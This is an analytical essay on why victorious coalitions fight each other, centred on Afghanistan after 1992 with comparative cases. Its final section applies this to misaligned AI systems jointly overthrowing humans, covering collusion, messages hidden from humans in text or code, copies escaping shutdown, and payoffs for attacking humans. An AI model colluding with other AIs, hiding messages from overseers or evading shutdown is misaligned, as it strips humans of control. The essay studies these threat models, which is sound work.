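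In a later statistical challenge, Balcells and colleagues tested whether rebel groups allied more or less often when one group in a pair had at least two-thirds of all the rebel fighters in the war, and found no clear effect. Their measure is crude, and they studied only groups fighting the same government, so their study would exclude the alliance between Massoud's government and Dostum in 1992 and 1993. Their results still suggest that Christia dismissed shared ideology too quickly, although the Afghan coalition of 1994 is good evidence for her argument.

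### Dostum's switch and Hekmatyar's refusal

Dostum's move in January 1994 is the best Afghan evidence for Christia's argument. According to the Library of Congress, Rabbani had seemed cornered in early 1993, when Wahdat was drawing away some of the Shia fighters who supported him and units from the old army were also defecting. His position began to improve in April. Massoud consolidated his hold on the Shomali plain north of Kabul, and Ismail Khan allied with Pashtun commanders in Helmand to extend his authority there from Herat, driving out forces allied with Hekmatyar. Dostum therefore left Rabbani after Rabbani's position had improved, and joined Hekmatyar, who had been losing ground.

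If Massoud had beaten Hekmatyar and Wahdat, he would have needed Dostum much less. Dostum would then have faced a stronger government that had never given him a secure place in any agreement. By joining the opposition, he made that victory less likely and gained partners who needed his aircraft and guns.

The timing does not fit perfectly, because Junbish had been in contact with Hezb-e Islami since the autumn of 1992, before Massoud's gains. Dostum may have started looking for new partners because he resented his exclusion from office, and the changing balance of power may have determined when he acted. Both motives fit Christia's theory, since exclusion from office also meant a small share of the spoils, but that makes it harder to tell which mattered more.

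Hekmatyar's refusal in 1992 fits less neatly, because he had never belonged to the alliance that took Kabul and so could not defect from it. The general commitment problem explains his refusal better. If he had joined the government, he would have been a junior partner without troops in the city. By staying outside with his army, he could hope that Massoud's coalition would fall apart, as it did within two years.

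According to Christia, no alliance is impossible in a war of this kind. Yet Massoud and Hekmatyar were never real allies in Kabul, even though they shared a religion and had belonged to the same student movement. Their long feud may be one reason. Another may be that both were leading contenders, so each would have been the other's most dangerous partner after a victory.

### What started the war and what prolonged it

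The fighting began because several rival armies reached Kabul as the government's army was dissolving, and nobody could keep them out. Hekmatyar and Massoud were already enemies, and neither could trust the other with control of the city. Hekmatyar bears particular responsibility for the bombardments that followed. In west Kabul, Ittihad and Wahdat held neighbouring streets, which was enough to start fighting between them even without a national dispute.

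Foreign patrons contributed to the outbreak mainly through the weapons they had supplied in the 1980s. Their aid after April 1992 could only sustain a war that had already begun. Ethnic fear also did more to prolong the war than to start it. It grew as the fighting went on, and every round of abductions gave the survivors another reason to reject the next truce.

Shifting alliances were the main reason no side won decisively. When Massoud seemed likely to defeat Hekmatyar, Wahdat and then Dostum moved to the other side, and the new balance lasted until the Taliban upset it. Hekmatyar, whom most people blamed for the fighting, abandoned Charasiab in February 1995, but his departure did not bring peace. Massoud used the opportunity to attack Wahdat. The battles among the victors inside Kabul ended the following month, when Massoud drove the last of his rivals out of the city.

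## Whether other coalitions of victors have fought

Writers who use the Afghan war as a precedent usually mean that when several armed groups win together and none is dominant, a long and destructive war among them is likely. Testing this claim requires knowing what share of such victories led to such a war, and how that compares with the share for coalitions that did have a dominant faction.

Afghanistan cannot provide either number. Suppose someone considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, so the expected rate is 50 per cent. A randomly chosen case that ended in a long war would raise this to about 67 per cent. But a case chosen because it ended in a long war is no evidence of how common such wars are, so the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. People cite Afghanistan because its victors fought. Estimating the rate also requires counting the coalitions that held together,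 which attract far less attention.

Rebel groups won nearly a quarter of the civil wars since 1945, according to IGCC's *When Rebels Win* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Kai Thaler. A single organisation won some of those wars, and one member clearly led the winning side in others. That leaves so few victories by coalitions without a dominant faction that reclassifying two or three could noticeably change the share in which the victors fought each other.

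Civil war also returns to many countries whose victors were not divided. About half of the countries that have had a civil war since the Second World War have had at least two, and some have had six, according to the foreword to a monograph by Mason. A second war after a divided victory might therefore have happened even if the victors had been united. Several studies have found that peace lasts longer after a rebel victory than after other endings, although *Theorising Variation in Political Stability in the Aftermath of Rebel Victories* (2019) questions this.

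### Winning coalitions of states

The closest thing to a complete count covers wars between states. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, report that in 12 of the 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815 (46 per cent), at least two members later went to war with each other. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 65 per cent.

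The victors of the First Balkan War are a well-known example. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro defeated the Ottoman Empire in 1912–13, and in June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over the division of the territory. That second war lasted only a few weeks, but in a tally of coalitions whose members fought each other, it would count the same as a war of several years.

Phillips and Wolford use the commitment problem to explain why some coalitions fought and others held together. When one winner is growing stronger than the others, it can't credibly promise not to use its new power against them. A defeated enemy that is still powerful can make that promise credible, because winners who fight each other risk losing everything to it. Phillips and Wolford's statistical tests fit the model, since shifts in power within a coalition were associated with a higher chance of war between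 its members, but only when the defeated side was not too strong.

In Kabul in 1992, Massoud and Hekmatyar had no such enemy to restrain them, because Najibullah's officers had joined the rival factions. The comparison with states is limited, however, because allied states usually have their own capitals and territory to return to, while the Afghan parties were dividing a single capital and government. The count of 26 coalitions also does not separate those with a dominant member from the rest.

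### Rivalry inside rebel alliances

For *In the Shadow of Rivalry* (2013), Zeigler compiled a dataset of alliances between rebel groups in civil wars from 1944 to 2001. Alliances whose members competed with each other were more likely to win. Civil war was also more likely to return after these alliances fought, however the first war had ended.

Zeigler's formal model connects the two results. A group in a divided alliance has two reasons to recruit fighters and acquire weapons, because it is fighting the government now and may have to fight its partners later. The extra forces help the alliance win, but they remain after the common enemy is gone. But rivalry can also delay victory, as it seems to have done in Afghanistan between 1989 and 1992.

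If Zeigler is right that competitive rebel alliances win more often, winning coalitions are a biased sample of all rebel alliances. For example, if half of all alliances were competitive, and these won 40 per cent of the time while the others won 20 per cent, two-thirds of the winners would be competitive. Winning coalitions would then be more likely than rebel alliances in general to fight among themselves afterwards.

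The finding about recurrence supports part of the general claim, but Zeigler's statistical models test competition rather than the absence of a dominant faction. Allies can be rivals even when one is much stronger than the other. He considers the members' relative size in a comparison of two cases, where he treats it, along with foreign influence and elections, as something that may ease or worsen competition. A recurrence can also be a war between the new government and the people it defeated, rather than a war among the victors.

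Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, found that peace was shorter after civil wars in which combatant groups had split. They modelled how long peace lasted after each war in two datasets of civil wars since the Second World War, and also matched wars with splits to otherwise similar wars without them. One possible reason for the shorter peace is that a faction that has broken away once can do so again, and may not feel bound by an agreement its former leaders signed.

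Matching removes only the differences that researchers have measured. Groups may split in wars that were already harder to end, perhaps because foreign states had more clients there. The effect of a split during the war is less clear. In *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012), Findley and Rudloff used a computer simulation and found that fragmentation did not always make wars longer, and that fragmented wars often ended in negotiated agreements.

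### Former allies after a settlement

*Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement* (Licklider and Atlas, 1999) examines four countries after negotiated settlements: Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1980, Chad in 1987 and Lebanon in 1989. In all four, the critical conflict was between people who had fought on the same side, although most advice to peacemakers concerns relations between former enemies.

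Conflict between former allies again reached the scale of civil war in Zimbabwe and Lebanon, after which the parties made new settlements that largely confirmed the old ones. In Sudan the former allies killed relatively few people, but their quarrel led the government to change its policy, and the original civil war resumed. Low violence among former allies therefore does not always mean that the peace is stable.

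Four cases cannot show how common conflict among former allies is, and all four wars ended in settlements with the enemy. After a settlement, some members of an alliance may think that others gave away too much. The victors in Kabul had no such complaint, because the communist government had left nothing to bargain over. But Licklider and Atlas do show that former allies also come into conflict in other countries and after negotiated settlements.

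### Strength, obedience and ideology

In *Conflict Among Rebels* (2020), Pischedda argues that a rebel group attacks a rival from the same ethnic population when the government is not an immediate threat and the group is so much stronger than the rival that it expects to win quickly. In his account, a group may also gamble on an attack because it expects to fall far behind its rival in strength.

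Comparing coalitions on the day of victory can be misleading, because a dominant faction may have become dominant by destroying its rivals earlier. Its peaceful takeover would look like a benefit of dominance, while the killing that produced the dominance would be counted as part of the earlier war.

The political scientist Peter Krause, in *The Structure of Success* (2014), proposes a way to measure strength before the outcome is known. He calls a group a hegemon if no other group in the movement is at least a third as strong in members, funding or popular support. A hegemon could outfight three rivals together if each were 30 per cent as strong as itself, but not four. So a hegemon in Krause's sense is not always a dominant faction as defined here. Krause was also studying whether national movements reach their goals, not whether the winners later fight.

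Philip Martin's *Insurgent Armies* (2021) examines field commanders rather than leaders, using a global dataset of winning armed movements since the Second World War and case studies of Zimbabwe and Côte d'Ivoire. Martin found that commanders were more likely to obey their new government if their movement had faced intense threats during the war. These commanders had less reason to challenge the rulers and less ability to raise followers of their own.

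In his earlier dissertation, Martin traced this to two kinds of wartime institution. Joint leadership bodies gave commanders some confidence that the politicians would keep their promises. Local administrations could make a commander more dangerous later, because people he governed well might support him against the capital. In *Strong Commanders, Weak States*, Martin (2025) develops the argument as it applies to integrating former rebels into national armies. In Afghanistan, the argument fits Massoud and Ismail Khan, whose well-run regions gave them independent armies, better than it fits the looters of west Kabul.

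Thaler puts more weight on ideology in *When the Rebels Win*, which contrasts the strong states that victorious rebels built in China, Cuba and Ethiopia with the weak ones that followed in Chad, Kosovo and Liberia. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states and others break them*, the outcome depends on how far the leaders wanted to change society and whether they meant to benefit a narrow group or most of the population. This is harder to apply to a coalition, whose members may each have an ambitious plan for the same state, as Hekmatyar and Massoud both did.

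| Work | What it measures | Outcome | Does it measure dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Wolford | Shifts in power among allied states | War between former partners | No, only changes in relative power |
| Zeigler | Competition within rebel alliances | Victory and recurrence | Not in the main tests; relative size in two cases |
| Rudloff and Findley | Splits in armed groups | Length of peace | No |
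| Licklider and Atlas | Relations between former allies | Violence after four settlements | No |
| Krause | Relative strength within a movement | Success of the movement | Yes, but not its effect on peace |
| Balcells and colleagues | Whether one group in a pair had two-thirds of all rebel fighters | Alliance during the war | Yes, but not its effect on peace |
| Martin | Wartime threats and institutions | Obedience of commanders | No |

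None of these works estimates how likely victors without a dominant faction are to turn on each other. Christia's data on 53 wars does not either, because it covers changes of alliance during the fighting. Together, the studies make it likely that divided winners have a higher risk of war than united ones, but they do not establish how much of that risk a dominant faction would remove.

### Chad, Somalia and Libya

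Individual cases can at least show how wars among victors begin. Three of the five coalitions in the table had no dominant faction, and the other two had one member that was clearly ahead.

| Case | Strongest faction | Patrons | Settlement | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad after 1979 | None; Goukouni Oueddei and Hissène Habré each had an army in the capital | Libya for Goukouni; later France and the United States for Habré | Coalition government of eleven factions, November 1979 | War for the capital, then for the country | Nine months in the capital from March 1980; wider war until 1987 |
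| Somalia after 1991 | None; the party that took Mogadishu split in two | Ethiopia had sheltered several groups | A conference in Djibouti confirmed one leader as president | War between the two halves of the winning party | Four months of heavy fighting from November 1991; civil war for decades |
| Libya after 2011 | None; the cities of Misrata and Zintan had strong militias | Qatar and Turkey on one side; Egypt and the United Arab Emirates on the other | Transitional council, then elections in July 2012 | Two rival governments and a national war | 2014 to 2020, with interruptions |
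| Ethiopia after 1991 | The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) and its allies; a separate front in Eritrea | Sudan had sheltered both | Transitional government; Eritrea left after a referendum in 1993 | The government quickly defeated a smaller partner; war with Eritrea later | A short campaign in 1992; two years from 1998 |
| Zimbabwe after 1980 | ZANU, Robert Mugabe's party | China for ZANU; the Soviet Union for its partner ZAPU | Lancaster House agreement, then elections | Mass killing in the areas that supported ZAPU | Mainly 1983 to 1987 |

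Chad's civil war looks most like Afghanistan's. The coalition formed in November 1979 made Goukouni president and his main rival, Habré, minister of defence, while both kept their own soldiers in N'Djamena. They began fighting for the city the following March. Libyan troops drove Habré out in December 1980, but he rebuilt his army in the east and took the capital in June 1982, after the Libyans had left. As in Afghanistan, the leaders shared out ministries without dealing with the private armies, and foreign support helped a beaten faction to return.

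In Somalia the winners were harder to count. The United Somali Congress, a party based on the Hawiye clan, drove President Siad Barre from Mogadishu in January 1991. One wing named the businessman Ali Mahdi Muhammad president, but the party's military leader, Muhammad Farah Aidid, refused to accept him. A researcher counting the armed parties in the capital that January might have found one dominant faction, but by November its two wings were shelling each other across the city. Human Rights Watch's Africa division estimated that the fighting killed about 14,000 people in four months.

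The main war among Libya's victors began more slowly. Militias from the western cities of Misrata and Zintan helped take Tripoli in August 2011. They kept their weapons and occupied different parts of the capital, but fought only small battles for nearly three years. In May 2014 General Khalifa Haftar began a campaign against Islamist militias in the east, and in July a coalition led by Misrata attacked the Zintan militias that held Tripoli's airport. Anyone classifying Libya at the end of 2013 would probably have counted it as a coalition that held together. When Haftar attacked Tripoli in 2019, some Zintan forces helped defend it alongside men from Misrata.

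### Coalitions that held

The best counterexample also comes from Afghanistan. In November 2001, the United Front took Kabul back from the Taliban with American air support. Its main member parties had all fought in the capital between 1992 and 1995. Al-Qaeda had assassinated Massoud two months earlier, and Hekmatyar was in exile in Iran. The Bonn Agreement of December 2001 made Hamid Karzai head of an interim government, in which Massoud's followers held the defence, interior and foreign ministries.

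This distribution of offices was not obviously fairer than the Peshawar Accord's. Dostum's men fought the Jamiat commander Atta Muhammad around Mazar-e Sharif several times over the next two years, but the battles stayed local, and no party bombarded Kabul. An international force of about 5,000 soldiers patrolled the city, and American aircraft could have destroyed any army that moved against it. The leaders also received foreign money and government posts that they would have lost by fighting.

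The old hatreds remained, so they cannot have been enough to cause a war. It is harder to say which of the changes mattered most. Hekmatyar opposed the new government and was outside the coalition, so its members did not have to share power with the man who had done most of the shelling in 1992. The Taliban survived across the border and soon began a new insurgency, so the winners still had the kind of enemy that Phillips and Wolford think can hold a coalition together. Massoud's heirs also had more troops in Kabul than any other Afghan faction, although they could not have defeated the Americans.

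Peace among the leaders did not produce a united army. The Belfer Center's *The Wartime Roots of Military Obedience and Defiance in Insurgent-Ruled States*, an outline of Martin's research, groups Afghanistan after 2001 with Libya and Côte d'Ivoire after 2011. In all three countries, the army fragmented and former rebel commanders kept their own armed networks, but only Libya then had a major war among the victors.

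In Côte d'Ivoire, regional rebel commanders helped install Alassane Ouattara as president in 2011. Some of them became rich and kept the loyalty of their men. In 2017, soldiers who had been rebels mutinied for money, and the government paid them. UN and French troops had fought on Ouattara's side at the end of the war and stayed afterwards, which made an attempt to seize the capital less likely to succeed.

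Nicaragua may be an example of a balanced coalition that held without foreign troops. The Sandinista movement had split into three factions in the 1970s. They reunited in March 1979, four months before they overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza, and each took three of the nine seats on a joint directorate. The directorate governed until the Sandinistas lost an election in 1990. But the factions had once belonged to one organisation, and they soon faced an American-backed insurgency that gave them reason to stay together. One of their best-known commanders, Edén Pastora, left and took up arms against them.

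Including Afghanistan's in 1992, four coalitions without a dominant faction fought long wars among themselves and three did not. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the general rate, but they show that such a war is not inevitable. The three coalitions that held had a surviving enemy, foreign troops or both, while the four that fought had neither in any useful form at first. A common enemy is not enough, since the Taliban's advance in 1995 did not unite the parties in Kabul.

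Foreign states can also create the problem. Popovic argues that sponsors initiate many rebel alliances by offering support. An alliance that exists because a sponsor wants it has no obvious reason to continue once the sponsor has achieved its aim. The seven Peshawar parties were in much the same position in 1992.

### What a dominant faction did in Zimbabwe and Ethiopia

ZANU and ZAPU had fought white minority rule in Rhodesia with separate armies, bases and patrons. In the election of February 1980, ZANU won 57 of the 80 seats open to black voters and ZAPU won 20. The vote showed which party had more support before either tried to settle the question by force. Mugabe then gave ZAPU's leader, Joshua Nkomo, a place in the cabinet.

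Former fighters from the two armies nonetheless fought in Bulawayo in November 1980 and again in February 1981. In 1982 Mugabe dismissed Nkomo after officials announced finding hidden weapons on ZAPU properties. Some of ZAPU's former soldiers deserted the new national army, fearing for their lives, and a few hundred armed dissidents operated in the west. From January 1983 the government sent in the Fifth Brigade, which North Korean instructors had trained and which answered to Mugabe. It killed, beat and starved civilians, most of them Ndebele. Common estimates of the dead range from 10,000 to 20,000. The killing ended with an agreement in December 1987 under which ZANU absorbed ZAPU.

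Licklider and Atlas count these years as a return to civil war, while the Belfer Center outline of Martin's work treats Zimbabwe as a success because ZANU built a powerful and obedient army. Both classifications are reasonable, since the army obeyed ZANU's orders, including orders to attack supporters of ZAPU, its former partner. The dissidents never threatened the capital, so ZANU's dominance prevented a war like Kabul's, but it also left ZAPU's supporters with no army that could protect them.

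In Ethiopia, much of the fighting between rebel groups came before the victory. During the 1970s the TPLF drove its rivals out of the northern region of Tigray, and in 1981 it helped the Eritrean People's Liberation Front expel a competing Eritrean movement. Both groups were therefore dominant in their own territories when they defeated the military government in May 1991. This fits Pischedda's account, and a comparison starting in 1991 would leave out much of the fighting between rebels.

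The Oromo Liberation Front joined the transitional government in Addis Ababa in 1991 with its own army. It withdrew in June 1992, accusing the TPLF's coalition of rigging regional elections. The government's much stronger forces defeated it in a short campaign and detained thousands of its fighters. The government's dominance made the war shorter, as the general claim predicts.

Separation postponed a larger conflict. The Eritreans had won their own country, so they did not need to compete for Addis Ababa, and the two governments stayed on good terms for several years. In May 1998 they went to war over their border, and tens of thousands of soldiers died before a ceasefire in June 2000. The TPLF's dominance inside Ethiopia ended in 2018, when it lost control of the federal government. Two years later it was at war in Tigray with the new federal government, which had Eritrean troops on its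 side.

In *Governing After War*, Liu describes the period after a rebel victory as a continuation of war, in which the winner must consolidate its hold on the state through "internal conquest". A weaker partner may be one of the obstacles to this. Dominance also worsens the commitment problem, because weaker partners cannot punish the winner for breaking a promise to share power. Total deaths may still be lower than in a war between equals, though this might make little difference to people in the weaker partner's home region.

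### The Taliban since 2021

The Taliban took Kabul for the second time on 15 August 2021. They had defeated the government almost alone, and they gave nearly every cabinet post to their own members. Their victory is the closest recent contrast with 1992 because it involved the same country and some of the same families. Sirajuddin Haqqani, who became interior minister, is the son of the commander whose forces captured Khost in 1991. He leads a network with its own history and supporters in the south-east.

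Disputes among the Taliban followed. In September 2021 the BBC reported a fierce argument in the presidential palace between followers of Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's chief negotiator with the Americans, and a minister from the Haqqani family. The Taliban denied it. Leaders in Kabul have since disagreed about girls' education and other matters with the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, who rules from Kandahar. After the authorities shut down the internet nationwide in late September 2025, the BBC reported that ministers in Kabul had arranged to restore it against Akhundzada's wishes.

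Nobody used an army to settle these disputes in the first four years. The Taliban had spent years as a single organisation, and its members had publicly accepted one leader's authority. Haqqani could have controlled a region, but a rebellion would have set him against most of the movement. Pakistan had much less influence over the Taliban than before, and the two were exchanging fire across the border in October 2025. An ambitious commander therefore could not count on Pakistan's help or assume that the threat from outside had gone.

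Commanders from ethnic minorities fared worse. In January 2022 the Taliban arrested one of their own commanders, an Uzbek named Makhdum Alam, and his supporters protested in the northern city of Maymana. That June Mahdi Mujahid, a Hazara who had been the Taliban's intelligence chief in Bamian, rebelled in his home district of Balkhab after they dismissed him. The Taliban sent troops to take the district, and residents accused them of killing civilians. Taliban forces killed Mujahid in August near the Iranian border.

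The defeated side suffered more than the Taliban's own dissidents. UN monitors recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers by the end of June 2023, although the Taliban had announced an amnesty. So the comparison with 1992 supports the claim that a dominant victor makes war among the winners less likely, but it is weak evidence about coalitions because the Taliban had few partners to share victory with.

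### Syria since December 2024

Syria is a harder test. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group from the north-western province of Idlib, led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. The Syrian National Army, a loose collection of Turkish-backed factions, fought beside it. Rebels from the south reached Damascus at about the same time. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States had armed against Islamic State, held most of the north-east and had not joined the offensive.

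HTS's main advantage in December 2024 was that it had one command and a working administration, and had spent years defeating other rebel groups in Idlib. It was not dominant by numbers. Estimates usually gave it no more than about 30,000 fighters, while the SDF claimed considerably more and the Syrian National Army had at least as many on paper. Someone who looked only at the number of armed groups would have expected the victors to fight each other as they did in Kabul after 1992.

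The first months in Syria went better than in Afghanistan. On 29 January 2025 the leaders of the main factions named Ahmed al-Sharaa, the head of HTS, interim president and agreed to dissolve their groups into a new army. The strongest southern faction dissolved itself in April after a confrontation with government forces. Turkey supported both the new government and the Syrian National Army, so the army's factions, the most likely challengers in the north, would have had to fight an ally of their own patron. In Kabul in 1992 the foreign patrons had favoured different factions.

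The government did not fully control the fighters of factions that had been dissolved on paper. In March 2025 supporters of Assad attacked security forces on the coast, and government troops and allied gunmen responded by killing members of the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. A UN commission put the dead at about 1,400, most of them civilians. Investigators implicated factions that had formally joined the army, including some that Turkey had backed. Massoud had also lacked full control of Ittihad's men at Afshar.

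In July 2025, government forces entered the southern province of Suwayda during fighting between Bedouin clans and the Druze, a religious minority with its own militias. More than 1,000 people died there that month. Israel bombed government forces in the province and the defence ministry in Damascus, which helped the Druze militias keep control of much of Suwayda. A foreign patron had again made it harder for the strongest faction to impose its terms, and had given a frightened minority some protection from that faction.

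The SDF was the only Syrian force that might have fought a long war with the government on fairly equal terms. In March 2025 its commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with al-Sharaa to merge it into the state by the end of the year. They could not settle whether it would join the army as complete units or as individual soldiers. Only complete units could have protected the Kurds if the government broke its promises. In January 2026 fighting began in Aleppo and the government attacked. Arab fighters and tribes deserted the SDF in large numbers, and it lost Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor within days. The United States, its patron for a decade, pressed the SDF to accept integration and did not defend it.

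On 30 January 2026 the SDF agreed to join the army in stages, with some brigades of its own, on worse terms than it might have obtained a year earlier. The campaign was far shorter and less destructive than the battles for Kabul, because the weaker side lost its patron and many of its fighters at once and could not recover. The campaign left the Kurds relying on a government now strong enough to break the agreement.

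## What the Afghan case says about conflict among several AI systems

Writers on AI risk have imagined several AI systems defeating humans together. These systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Some writers expect the systems to fight afterward until one is left, and others expect them to negotiate a division. The Afghan war helps to judge these predictions only where the imagined conflict has the same causes as the real one.

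### From a battle royale to a treaty

An early scenario, the battle royale, begins with AI systems that each aim to devote the whole world to a single goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible cannot share the world with one whose goal is to make pencils, because neither can use resources the other has already used. Successive versions of one system would also conflict if its developers changed its goal in between. Some of these systems might pool their knowledge to defeat humans, but they would then fight until only one goal remained.

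Each system also has to decide when to move against humans. Its chance of ending up in control is roughly its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of equally strong contenders. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humans today and this chance doubles every year, while the number of contenders starts at one and grows by half every year. After six years the system has a 64 per cent chance of defeating humans, but there are about 11 contenders, so waiting has raised its overall chance from 1 per cent to almost 6 per cent. If instead the chance of defeating humans grows by half every year and the number of contenders doubles, the system's overall chance falls every year, and it does best to attack immediately, however poor the odds.

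In one variant, the systems keep attacking whichever of them is closest to winning, sometimes alongside humans. Something similar happened in Kabul in January 1994, when Dostum joined Hekmatyar against Massoud, whose position had been improving.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers how AI systems might come to act together. He describes a world where they run factories, data centres and investment firms, and also monitor each other for bad behaviour. A single system that rebelled would fail because the others would stop it, but if each system expected the rest to rebel, it would make sense to join them. Christiano compares these two stable situations to those before and during a revolt or coup, and thinks a war or a visible loss of human control could shift the world from one to the other. Najibullah's promise to resign had a comparable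 effect on his officers in March 1992. Christiano does not discuss how the AI systems would divide power afterwards.

Others think that AI systems could win without much cooperation, because the Spanish conquistadors fought each other during their conquests and still succeeded. In Peru, the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro went to war in 1537 over Cuzco, the Inca capital, while Inca forces were still resisting. Pizarro's side executed Almagro, and Almagro's supporters later murdered Pizarro, but Spain kept Peru. This is a good reason to doubt that infighting among conquerors saves their victims, and it is another example of victors fighting over a capital.

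By December 2023 a more detailed case for cooperation had appeared. Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, rejects the hope that humans could stay in control by setting such systems against each other. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can.) The argument has several parts:

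- Very capable systems would reason in increasingly similar ways, so each could predict whether the others would keep a bargain, even without discussing it.
- They could build a common successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, then hand over all their resources to it.
- They could hide messages to each other in ordinary text or computer code that humans would not notice.
- Even without such methods, they could negotiate with each other far more often and more precisely than with humans, who would lose out.

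In a footnote, Ruthenis concedes that each system might sabotage the successor to favour its own goals. Ruthenis answers that humans sometimes cooperate on treaties, and that cryptography might let the systems verify that a successor has the agreed goals before approving it. The first answer is weak support for a lasting division of power, since the Peshawar and Islamabad accords failed. Such verification would be a real difference from Afghanistan, but nobody has shown that it is possible.

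Another suggestion is that AI systems would not rely on promises, and would arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. The Afghan parties kept such power, because each entered Kabul with its own soldiers. No party could cheat the others out of everything, but each could start a war. Retained power keeps the peace only if attacking would leave the attacker worse off, for example because the victim could still retaliate after the first blow.

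The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a negotiated division in detail. In this fictional account, set mostly in 2027, a misaligned American system named Agent-4 allies with China's leading system, which is also misaligned and later takes the name Deep-2. They mix their copies throughout the Chinese developer's operations so that neither can seize power alone. The United States and then China stop running Agent-4, but it has already sent copies of itself abroad. More than a dozen countries refuse American inspections and begin using it.

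By the end of the year, the two systems have military resources and are preparing biological weapons, but they estimate only a 10 per cent chance of overthrowing humans. They offer a deal to Elara-3, an American system that does what its developers intended. Deep-2 will receive half of outer space, Agent-4 will receive a quarter, and Elara-3 will manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement.

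The deal holds in the story, but according to an author's note, it could equally have collapsed into a world war, and the peaceful branch was easier to model. The scenario therefore illustrates what an agreement would require but doesn't show that one is likely. An important difference from Kabul is that the misaligned systems negotiate before they have defeated anyone.

### The payoffs from attacking first

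The battle royale includes a numerical example with two AI systems both preparing to overthrow humans. Each can attack the other now or wait and grow stronger. The numbers are each system's percentage chance of ending up in control.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 51 |
| A attacks | A 51, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by attacking, and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

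The result depends on a one-point difference. Suppose a system that attacks a waiting partner loses two points, perhaps because the attack damages computers it was trying to capture. It then gets 49, less than the 50 it would get by waiting. Any loss above one point makes mutual waiting stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But mutual attack also remains stable, because a system that expects an attack gets 20 by attacking and only 10 by waiting.

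Each system's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. With a two-point penalty, A loses one point by attacking if B was going to wait and gains ten points if B was going to attack. A penalty this small makes peace possible but not secure, because A does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance, or about 9 per cent, that B will. With an 11-point penalty, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

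The numbers also show that this example is about betrayal before victory. If both systems wait, their chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so humans are certain to lose. If one attacks, the chances add up to 61 per cent, and if both attack, 40 per cent. In the remaining 39 or 60 per cent of cases neither system wins, presumably because humans stop them. The Afghan counterpart is Hezb-e Islami's raids on Massoud's forces in the 1980s, which helped the communist government. The 50:50 payoff already includes the war after victory, which each system has an even chance of winning, so the example assumes that war and does not explain it.

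Suppose two AI systems have defeated humans and must divide the gains, and that a war between them would destroy a fifth of the total. If the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the weaker 40 per cent, their expected shares from fighting are 48 and 32 per cent of the original gains. Both would do better with a common successor that weighted their goals 60 to 40.

But each system must consider that the other might rig the successor and leave it with nothing. The stronger system would accept the merger if it thought this risk was below 20 per cent, because 80 per cent of 60 is 48. The weaker has the same limit, since 80 per cent of 40 is 32. This limit equals the share of the prize that war would destroy. Systems that expected war to destroy little would need almost perfect proof of each other's honesty, while those that expected it to destroy most of the prize could accept a doubtful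 merger. Even the prospect of great destruction doesn't guarantee a deal, since the Afghan leaders kept fighting while they wrecked the city they wanted.

### Which causes of the Afghan war would recur?

The scenarios differ most over whether anyone could enforce a division and whether the winners could divide the prize at all.

| Cause in Afghanistan | Battle royale | Common successor | Consensus-1 treaty |
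|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | Assumed | Only until the systems build one | Only until the systems build one |
| A prize that rivals could not divide | Assumed | Denied | Denied |
| Patrons who resupplied the losers | Absent | Absent | Present before the treaty |
| Units and parties that changed sides | Parties only | Absent | Mostly absent |
| Uncertainty about relative strength | Not in the example | Largely assumed away | Present, but inspections reduce it |

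**No enforcer.** In the battle royale scenario, the only third party strong enough to punish an attacker is another AI system, which would have its own reasons to destroy both sides. In the other two scenarios, the AI systems solve this by creating an enforcer. But while they are building it, they could face the same commitment problem that made the Afghan accords fail. The Islamabad Accord's Defence Council failed at this stage.

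In the AI Futures Project's account, this interval lasts almost a year, because Consensus-1 needs special computer chips that take that long to manufacture in sufficient numbers. Until then, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, while foreign inspectors watch the data centres. These measures resemble the withdrawal of heavy weapons from Kabul that the Islamabad Accord required, except that the governments actually carry them out, which they can do because humans still control the data centres. AI systems that had already defeated every government would have no neutral inspectors to call on.

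The shares in this treaty make the enforcer even more important. The United States and Elara-3 would probably win an all-out war, but they accept a quarter of space, half of Deep-2's share, because war would kill many people and they are less willing to gamble. If Elara-3 kept growing stronger and its attitude to risk changed, it and its human allies would have good reason to reopen the bargain, and only Consensus-1 would prevent this.

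The Afghan parties could not divide the international recognition that went with Kabul. In the battle royale scenario, the whole world is equally indivisible because each AI system is assumed to want everything for one goal. Systems with other goals would have more room to compromise. Some of those Christiano describes might want only to control the computer that records their own training scores. Even two systems that want everything, such as a paperclip maker and a pencil maker, could divide distant planets, since each would rather have half than a small chance of all.

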